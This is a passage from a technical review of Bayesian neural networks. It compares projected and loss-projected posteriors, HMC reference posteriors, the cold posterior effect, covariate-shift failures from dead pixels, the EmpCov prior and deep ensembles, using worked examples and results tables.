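The steps approach (1, −1, 0), which lies on the line where the planes meet. After the first round, each round multiplies the error by 1/3, the squared cosine of the angle between the two rows of the Jacobian, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The rate given in *Bayes without Underfitting* is too fast because it includes one squared cosine for each batch, which would multiply the error by 1/9 per round here.

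Similar examples in different batches slow the method down. If the two training inputs were 1 and 1.1, each round would remove only 0.6% of the error, and reducing it a hundredfold would take more than 750 rounds. Putting both examples in the same batch would solve the problem immediately, but we can't do that for every similar pair in a large dataset.

For batches of S examples with O outputs each, the method stores one inverted matrix of size SO × SO per batch. On MNIST with batches of 32, these matrices have 192 million entries in total and take up only about 0.8 gigabytes. Each round requires a pass through the data, so a draw with 100 rounds takes about as long as 100 epochs of training, which makes it slow to collect many draws.

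### Preserving losses instead of outputs

Storage grows with the square of the number of outputs. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, even batches of one image would require more than a trillion entries. Miani and colleagues reduce the storage by giving each training example a single row, the gradient of its loss, instead of one row per output. They call the result the loss-projected posterior.

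By the chain rule, the gradient of an example's loss is a linear combination of the Jacobian rows for its outputs. So every direction that preserves the outputs also preserves the loss to first order, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the first class is correct. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.10, 0.09 and 0.01. Lowering the second logit by 1 and raising the third by 9 therefore leaves the loss unchanged to first order, but it raises the third class's probability from 1% to about 99%.

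The constraint also disappears for any example that a network trained with squared error fits exactly, because the gradient of that example's loss is then zero and every direction preserves the loss to first order. For the quadratic through two points, the loss-projected posterior has the full variance of 1/α in all three directions, including those that change the training outputs. *Bayes without Underfitting* states that the two methods are identical for a network with one output, but this is true only if the loss gradients aren't zero. Classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss avoid the problem because their gradients get small but never reach zero.

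### Variance without sampling

For some purposes we need only the variance of a prediction. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that span the determined directions. By Pythagoras, the variance under the projected posterior with α = 1 is

‖J(x)‖² − ‖J(x)U‖².

For the quadratic at x = 2, this is 21 − 19 = 2.

U is hard to store. With 200 million weights, even 100 columns take up 80 gigabytes. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg combined two techniques in 2024 to address this. The first, the Lanczos algorithm, finds the leading eigenvectors of the GGN matrix by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and needs only the last three vectors in memory. But rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the usual remedy requires storing all the earlier vectors to compare each new one with them.

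The second technique, sketching, compresses each vector as soon as the algorithm produces it. A sketch flips the signs of random entries, applies a Fourier transform and keeps a random selection of s numbers. This approximately preserves lengths and angles, so it is enough to make the compressed vectors perpendicular at the end. With s = 100,000, a hundred compressed vectors take 40 megabytes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is about √(kO/s) for k vectors and O outputs, or 3% for these hundred vectors and one output. But the error in the final answer can be much larger, because the method subtracts two numbers that may be almost equal. In the quadratic, a 5% error in the 19 would change the answer of 2 by almost half.

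For a LeNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, the method gave an MNIST digit higher uncertainty than a clothing image 94% of the time, using a total memory of three weight vectors. Linearized Laplace did so 80% of the time under the same limit. The method failed for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST and shown Fashion-MNIST. It gave the clothing image higher uncertainty only 26% of the time, far worse than guessing, while a diagonal Laplace approximation did so 94% of the time.

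### Accuracy and unfamiliar images

Miani and colleagues compared both posteriors with the trained network alone. On test images, the projected posterior had the same accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the MAP estimate to three decimals:

| Dataset | Accuracy, MAP and projected | Accuracy, loss-projected | NLL, MAP and projected | NLL, loss-projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.977 | 0.949 | 0.080 | 1.225 |
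| Fashion-MNIST | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.325 | 1.529 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 0.422 | 2.643 |

The projected posterior neither harmed nor improved predictions for familiar images. The loss-projected posterior harmed them on three of the four datasets, and its NLL on CIFAR-10 was worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess.

*Bayes without Underfitting* also reports that the loss-projected posterior improves calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The calibration errors given for these four datasets can't be standard ones. On MNIST, the MAP estimate has an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 97.7%, so its calibration error can't exceed 0.042, but the reported value is 0.787. The loss-projected posterior has an average confidence of 81.3% and an accuracy of 94.9%, so its error is at least 0.136,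 which means it made calibration worse, at least on MNIST.

The projected posterior was more useful for recognizing unfamiliar images. The scores below are again the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one:

| Trained on | Shown | MAP | Projected | Loss-projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.899 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.914 |
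| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.664 | 0.867 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.800 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.966 |

The improvement is large for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and at most 0.02 in the other rows. The methods also used different measures of uncertainty, the largest variance among the class scores for the posteriors and the highest class probability for the MAP estimate. Laplace diffusion performed about as well as the MAP estimate on such tests, which fits the idea that the free directions account for most of the uncertainty about unfamiliar images.

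A test on photographs of faces helps to separate the effect of projection from that of correlated weights. Miani and colleagues trained a network with four million weights on the CelebA dataset, leaving out some kinds of faces, and tested whether uncertainty could pick these out:

| Method | Bald | Eyeglasses | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network's largest score | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Diagonal linearized Laplace | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
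| Low-rank linearized Laplace | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sketched Lanczos | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Projected posterior | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The last three methods all keep correlations between weights, and they perform nearly the same. Most of the improvement over the diagonal approximation therefore seems to come from the correlations. Removing the remaining variance in the directions the data determine matters little.

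On ImageNet, with a transformer of 28 million weights, the loss-projected posterior lowered the calibration error from 0.136 to 0.107, but accuracy fell from 0.726 to 0.716 and NLL rose from 1.358 to 1.427. Its score for recognizing images from another dataset, Places365, was 0.756, compared with 0.751 for the MAP estimate. The experiment was mainly meant to show that the method can run at this size, and it shows this more clearly than it shows a benefit.

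The theory also fits these networks loosely, since the LeNet again has fewer weights than training outputs. If we ran the projection on the full training set until it converged, the only directions left would generally be those from continuous symmetries, which don't change any prediction. Stopping after a limited number of rounds leaves some movement in weakly determined directions, which would be the source of the uncertainty in such a network. The number of rounds is then a hidden setting that controls how much variance remains. The ImageNet transformer differs because the loss projection has only about 1.28 million rows for 28 million weights, which leaves most directions free.

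### Noisy data

Zero variance at the training inputs is right only if the labels are nearly free of noise. In the two-weight model with prior variance 1, the exact posterior variance at the training input (1, 1) is 0.01 for a noise variance of 0.01, but 0.67 for a noise variance of 1. The projected posterior gives zero in both cases. If a network has memorized a wrong label, every sample from the projected posterior predicts that label, with no variance to indicate uncertainty. Miani and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't resolved how to apply their method to very noisy data.

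*VIKING* (Matthiesen, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives the determined directions their own variance. Its approximate posterior has one subspace for uncertainty on the training data and another for uncertainty elsewhere, so unlike the mean-field family, it can narrow the determined directions without narrowing the free ones. Matthiesen and colleagues fit this posterior during training with variational inference, using a version of alternating projections that works on random batches. They report state-of-the-art results on a wide range of current models, though the repeated projections make training slower than with a mean-field method.

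A single variance for all the determined directions is still a compromise. For the quadratic with unit noise and α = 1, the exact posterior variances along its two determined directions are 0.23 and 0.63, and the common value that maximizes the ELBO is 0.33. In a large network the eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude, so a single variance fits the exact variances much less well.

### A bound that counts determined directions

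Miani also used the division into free and determined directions to derive a PAC-Bayes bound for models that are linear in their weights. The bound uses the Laplace covariance, (JᵀJ + αI)⁻¹, which keeps a small variance in the determined directions. The projected posterior can't be used in such a bound because it has no variance in those directions, so its divergence from an ordinary Gaussian prior is infinite.

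Let w be the centre of this Gaussian, λ_max the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, and k again the number of determined directions. If we cap the squared error at 1 for each new example and average it over draws of the weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ (2/N)·[Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + k·ln(1 + λ_max/α) + α‖w‖² + ln(2√N/δ)].

Along the free directions, the Gaussian has the same variance as the prior, so extra free directions add nothing to the divergence. The total number of weights therefore doesn't appear in it.

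The bound is useful only if the training examples share most of their determined directions. With N = 10,000 and λ_max/α = 10,000, the term with k adds 0.18 if there are 100 determined directions. If every example adds its own direction, k = 10,000 and the term is 18, far above the maximum possible error of 1. A sharper version replaces this term with the sum of ln(1 + λᵢ/α), to which weakly determined directions add little. The need for shared directions is in tension with the projected posterior, which is uncertain about a new input only if that input would add a direction of its own.

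The bound also requires the features to be fixed before we see the training data. A network linearized at its trained weights violates this because its Jacobian depends on the data through ŵ, so the bound doesn't yet apply to the linearized networks in these experiments. Miani sketches an extension to nonlinear networks that first spreads the weights along the curved set where the training outputs are equal, then adds a small variance across it. The argument is informal and requires the network to be sufficiently smooth.

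## Does averaging over the posterior predict better than a single trained network?

On familiar images, averaging over the projected posterior gave the same accuracy as the trained network alone. This doesn't tell us how well the exact posterior would predict. A poor average can come from a poor approximation or from a prior or likelihood that doesn't suit the data. In the second case, a better approximation only brings us closer to a posterior that predicts poorly. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) argued that neural networks have this second problem, and questioned the value of more accurate approximations if so.

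Averaging over the exact posterior provably gives the best predictions on average if the data come from the model, with weights drawn from its prior. Photographs and film reviews don't come from such a model, so we need experiments to find out whether averaging predicts better on them.

### Why an average can lose to one network

Suppose three draws from a posterior assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. The average probability is 0.63, and its logarithm is −0.46, while the average of the three logarithms is −0.84. The log score of an averaged prediction is always at least as high as the average log score of its members, because the logarithm is concave.

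But the trained network sits near a peak of the posterior density and usually fits the data better than a random draw. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, its score is −0.36 and it beats the average. Averaging therefore beats the trained network only if it gains more from the disagreement between draws than it loses from their lower quality.

### An almost exact reference

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), regardless of how much computation it took. They computed every gradient on the full training set and kept the step that accepts or rejects each move, so the samples would come from the true posterior if the chains ran long enough.

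Their main networks were a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a recurrent network for classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced batch normalization, which makes the likelihood of one image depend on the others in its batch. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image.

On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour on 512 TPU chips. Three chains of 290 samples, of which they discarded the first 50, add up to about 61 million passes through the data. A single network took 500 passes, and an ensemble of 50 took 25,000. (A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starting weights.)

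| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Same predicted class as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% (one chain against the other two) | 70.91% |
| Single network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 75.40% |

HMC had the highest accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. So averaging over something close to the exact posterior predicts better than a single network on ordinary test images. The ensemble achieved about 80% of that accuracy gain with roughly 1/2,400 of the passes.

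The single network is a weak baseline, though. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with data augmentation, batch normalization and all 50,000 training images (the HMC study used 40,960), and it reached 92.22% accuracy, well above the HMC average. For accuracy alone on CIFAR-10, augmenting the data would work better than sampling the posterior.

We also can't be sure that the chains converged. Izmailov and colleagues found that the spread between chains closely matched the spread within them for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but some individual weights mixed badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the CIFAR-10 samples and found that the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some corrupted images, much more than accuracy varied within a chain. The chains seem to have explored different regions. One chain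 also disagreed with the other two about the class of 6% of the ordinary test images, so the uncertainty in the reference is not much smaller than the ensemble's 8.5% disagreement with it.

### Cooling the posterior

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had found that the posterior predicted worse than a single network. They could fix this by sharpening it with a temperature T below one:

p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(data | w)·p(w)]^(1/T).

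At temperature T = 1, the posterior is the ordinary one. As T goes to zero, all the probability concentrates on the MAP estimate. With a Gaussian prior, cooling the posterior to temperature T has the same effect as counting every training example 1/T times and multiplying the prior variance by T.

Cooling reduces uncertainty along the free directions too. In the two-weight model with one observation at the input (1, 1), setting T = 0.1 cuts the variance at that input from 0.01 to 0.001. It also cuts the variance at (1, −1) from 2 to 0.2, even though the observation carries no information about that input. Raising only the likelihood to the power 1/T, as some methods do, would leave that variance at 2.

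For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that predictions improved markedly below T = 0.1 and stayed good down to 0.0001. For IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this the cold posterior effect. They also found that the successful samplers in earlier papers had all used some form of cooling, in two cases by accident. One group had used T = 1/√N because of a programming mistake.

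### What happens without augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with and without augmentation. These are the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (a lower NLL is better):

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
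| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling added about four percentage points with augmentation but made predictions worse without it. The type of normalization did not change the direction of the effect. On IMDB, which was run without augmentation, HMC predicted best at T = 1 among temperatures from 0.03 to 10.

Wenzel and colleagues had already tried a ResNet without augmentation or batch normalization. They called the result "slightly inconclusive" but thought a cold posterior effect remained. Izmailov and colleagues interpreted the same plot as showing nearly optimal performance at T = 1.

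Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain the connection through how much one label can teach a classifier. Suppose that, before seeing the label of a training image, we consider every combination of class probabilities equally likely. After one label, the expected probability of that class is 2/(C+1) for C classes, or 18% for ten classes and 2% for a hundred. Cooling counts the label 1/T times and gives

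(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T),

which is 92% for ten classes at T = 0.01. Image datasets have few wrong labels, so 92% is a far more sensible belief than 18%.

Augmentation makes the problem worse. Training code usually averages the log-likelihood over the altered copies of an image, so each of ten copies counts as a tenth of a label. If the model treated the copies as unrelated images, the expected probability of each copy's label would be 1.1/10.1, or 11%, and T = 0.1 would bring it back to 18%. Real networks treat the copies as similar, so the probability falls less. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a remedy that leaves the temperature at one. Their formula starts with a count of one for every class, and they lower the counts for the classes that weren't observed. With 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, a single label gives its class an expected probability of 2/2.09, or 96%.

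On this account, cooling should help somewhat even without augmentation, but the HMC study didn't find that it did. A likely reason is that the weight prior doesn't make all class probabilities equally likely. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide weight prior strongly favours confident classifiers.

### Curated labels and bad priors

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, proposed dataset curation as an explanation for cold posteriors. Suppose five annotators label each picture and the curators keep it only if all five agree. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five choose that class is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The proper likelihood is therefore the usual one raised to the fifth power, which is the same as cooling the likelihood to T = 1/5.

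Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested these three explanations of the cold posterior effect separately. Artificially curating data could produce the effect, but it did not arise in a real curated dataset. Augmentation was sufficient to cause the effect but not necessary. When they varied the relative importance of the prior and the likelihood, they found that the effect was strongly linked to the prior. They concluded that cold posteriors in practice probably have no single cause and no simple fix. Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way. The effect persisted, so errors in how training code counts augmented copies don't fully explain it.

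The evidence against the prior is suggestive but indirect. Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 weights from a standard Gaussian prior and found that each draw put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about photographs. Changing the prior variance didn't remove the effect, but Izmailov and colleagues found good predictions over a wide range of variances. On IMDB, three prior shapes gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

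### Cooling as a correction for the approximation

Wenzel and colleagues had largely ruled out poor inference as the cause of the effect. Their sampler agreed with HMC on small networks with data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 was best, and changing the batch size didn't remove the effect on CIFAR-10. But the small networks had only ten units per layer, so the agreement is limited evidence that the sampler is accurate on a ResNet. On IMDB, Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel's code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, up from 81% in the original paper. At least that part of the effect seems to depend on how the sampler is run.

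For mean-field variational inference, poor inference is clearly one reason cooling helps. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood. They proved that if all weights have the same prior variance, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact one. Cooling to temperature T multiplies the mean-field variances by T and leaves the mean unchanged, so some temperature at or below one makes the average variance match the exact value.

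In the two-weight model, the mean-field approximation gives both weights a variance of 1/101:

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field, T = 1 | Mean-field, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.00995 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |

Halving the temperature almost exactly corrects the error at the training input. But at (1, −1), where the variance is already a hundred times too small, it also halves the variance. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues found that a temperature above one works better for inputs unlike the training data. More cooling is needed as the number of weights grows. When 10,000 weights share one observation, as in the earlier example where the mean-field variance was 0.99 instead of 0.0099, the right temperature at the training input is 0.01.

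Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested seven posterior approximations with four prior families at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The prior family made little difference, and the inference method mattered much more. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and predicted worst even at their best temperatures, while linearized Laplace gave mixed results. Their Laplace covariance was diagonal, which in a linear model gives the same variances as mean-field inference, so the theorem by Odgers and colleagues offers an explanation for both results.

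Particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart, gave the best results. They were also the least sensitive to temperature, especially when the repulsion acted on the weights. A temperature of T multiplies the pull towards high posterior density by 1/T but leaves the repulsion unchanged, so at very low temperatures these methods are in effect ordinary deep ensembles. If performance hardly changes as T falls, the repulsion between weights contributes little to it.

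Cheng and colleagues varied only the prior's shape, not its scale, so their result doesn't fully rule out the prior as a cause. *Bayesian neural network priors revisited* (Fortuin and colleagues, 2022) had found that heavy-tailed priors helped when a sampler explored the posterior. The cold posterior effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures gave better scores in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action in simple video games.

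The cold posterior effect is not good evidence that exact Bayesian averaging fails on ordinary test data. Data augmentation and crude approximations can each produce the effect, and HMC without augmentation didn't need cooling. How much the prior contributes to the effect is still unsettled.

### Dead pixels

HMC had one serious failure in the HMC study. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was no better than a single network and about six points worse than the ensemble. With the strongest pixelation, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

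*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to directions in input space along which every training input is zero. Covariate shift means that the inputs change after training while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. In MNIST, the corner pixels are zero (black) in every training image, so the first-layer weights that multiply them don't affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights is the same as its prior, as it is for free directions in a linear model. Weight decay instead pulls these weights to zero, where the prior density is highest.

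Take a hidden unit ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₂ is a dead pixel. Suppose the data have determined that w₁ = 1, and w₂ has a standard Gaussian prior. With x₁ = 1, the MAP estimate gives an output of 1 whatever happens to x₂. The posterior gives:

| Brightness x₂ of the dead pixel | Mean output | Standard deviation | Draws with an output of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 16% |
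| 2 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 31% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.25 | 42% |

An image has many dead pixels, so even faint noise across them is enough to matter. A hundred dead pixels, each with noise of standard deviation 0.2, have about the same effect as one dead pixel with a brightness of 2.

Averaging more draws doesn't help. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions have mean zero and cancel, so the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. ReLU cuts off the negative contributions and keeps the positive ones, which shifts the mean as well. Linearized Laplace and the projected posterior avoid this shift because their mean prediction is always that of the trained network, and averaging only makes it less certain.

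The same thing happens with any linear dependence between inputs. If two pixels always have equal brightness in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, as in the two-weight model. For a convolutional network, the dependence has to hold within the small patches that its filters cover. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt the posterior average badly but hardly affected the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

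This also explains why cruder methods did better on corrupted images. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks their weights on dead pixels. Without weight decay, those weights stay at their random starting values and the advantage disappears. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues concluded that when a Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, this may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

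### A prior that follows the data

Since the likelihood doesn't depend on these weights, only a different prior can change their posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed one they call EmpCov, for the first layer only. If C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights of each unit get the prior covariance

aC + εI,

where a sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. In directions where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is just ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it doesn't count the labels twice.

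With ε = 0.0001, the weight on the dead pixel has a standard deviation of 0.01. Even at a brightness of 5, the unit's output then has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 3.25, and its mean stays at 1.

In experiments with HMC, this prior improved accuracy on most kinds of shift and made the posterior average competitive with deep ensembles. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the average still did worse than the MAP estimate, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a further prior that restricts the sum of the weights. Cooling was a poor substitute for these priors because it helped against some kinds of noise but hurt on brightness changes, and made little difference on average.

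EmpCov gains this robustness by reducing uncertainty in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If we train the two-weight model on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the standard prior gives a variance of 2 at (1, −1), and EmpCov gives 0.0002. The small variance is what we want if the new input differs from the training inputs only because of camera noise. But if it differs because it contains something the network has never seen, the standard prior is better, since its large variance warns us that the prediction may be unreliable. We can't tell from the training data which case applies.

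### Is it worth the cost?

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction* (Wilson, 2020) gives the main argument for averaging. Neural networks can represent many different explanations of the same data, and choosing one discards the rest. The paper's simplest example is a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior. If the first flip is tails, the MAP estimate gives later flips a probability of tails of 1, while the posterior average gives 2/3. After 60 tails in 100 flips, the probabilities are 0.600 and 0.598. Averaging matters when data are too scarce to determine the parameters, which is always the case for an overparameterized network.

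Unlike the coin, a network may not have a sensible prior. With little data, the prior has more influence on the prediction, so a bad one does more damage. When Wenzel and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 training set, the posterior's predictions worsened gradually while the single network's got much worse. On IMDB, the posterior's predictions worsened faster than the single network's. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also found cases where the posterior average predicted worse than the MAP estimate on very small datasets, because more input directions stay constant by chance when there are few examples.

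On familiar data, the likelihood mostly determines a network's predictions, and the prior on its weights has little effect. Both sides of the debate over these priors are describing tests on such data. Critics say the priors mean little because nobody has beliefs about the value of an individual weight, and supporters reply that the architecture matters most and that predictions barely change with the prior. On shifted inputs the prior matters a great deal, mainly through its covariance. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that heavier-tailed priors didn't help there, whereas changing the prior covariance of a single layer did.

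Kobialka and colleagues cite a 2024 position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues as an example of the remaining doubts about sampling and weight priors. But Papamarkou and colleagues defend Bayesian deep learning in that paper. They argue that accuracy on large image and text datasets is too narrow a test, and that Bayesian methods have more to offer in estimating uncertainty, choosing which data to collect, learning from a changing stream of data, and science. Kobialka and colleagues found weights that resemble their prior, but this doesn't settle the doubts about priors, because weights can resemble a prior that doesn't describe sensible functions.

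Deep ensembles are the strongest competitor to posterior averaging. They need no prior beyond weight decay, and their training is easy to run in parallel. Supporters of Bayesian deep learning often count them as a success of their own, because an ensemble also averages over good weight settings. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to HMC's than those of mean-field inference, which is generally considered Bayesian. Whether ensembles support Bayesian averaging or replace it therefore depends partly on which methods are called Bayesian. Unlike a posterior average, an ensemble weights solutions by how often training finds them and ignores the spread around each one.

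Uncertainty estimates are a limited argument for averaging over the posterior, because a specialized detector recognized unfamiliar images more reliably. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, where 0.5 is guessing. The specialized detector, which measures distances between hidden features, scored 0.991. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, HMC scored 0.857, the ensemble 0.853 and the specialized detector 0.882.

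At larger scales, most of the benefit seems to come from training rather than averaging. On ImageNet, a single network using the mean weights from Shen and colleagues' variational optimizer outperformed an ordinarily trained one. Averaging predictions over 64 posterior draws added little and took 64 times as much computation per prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks needs a similar amount of computation per prediction and also requires 50 training runs.

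Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing an ensemble-type method first, tuning its temperature second, and considering the prior family last. This is sensible for image classifiers of the size they tested, up to ResNet18. Fine-tuned language models are different. When the data leave almost all of a model's parameter directions unconstrained, there are more solutions to average over, but the prior also has far more influence on the predictions.
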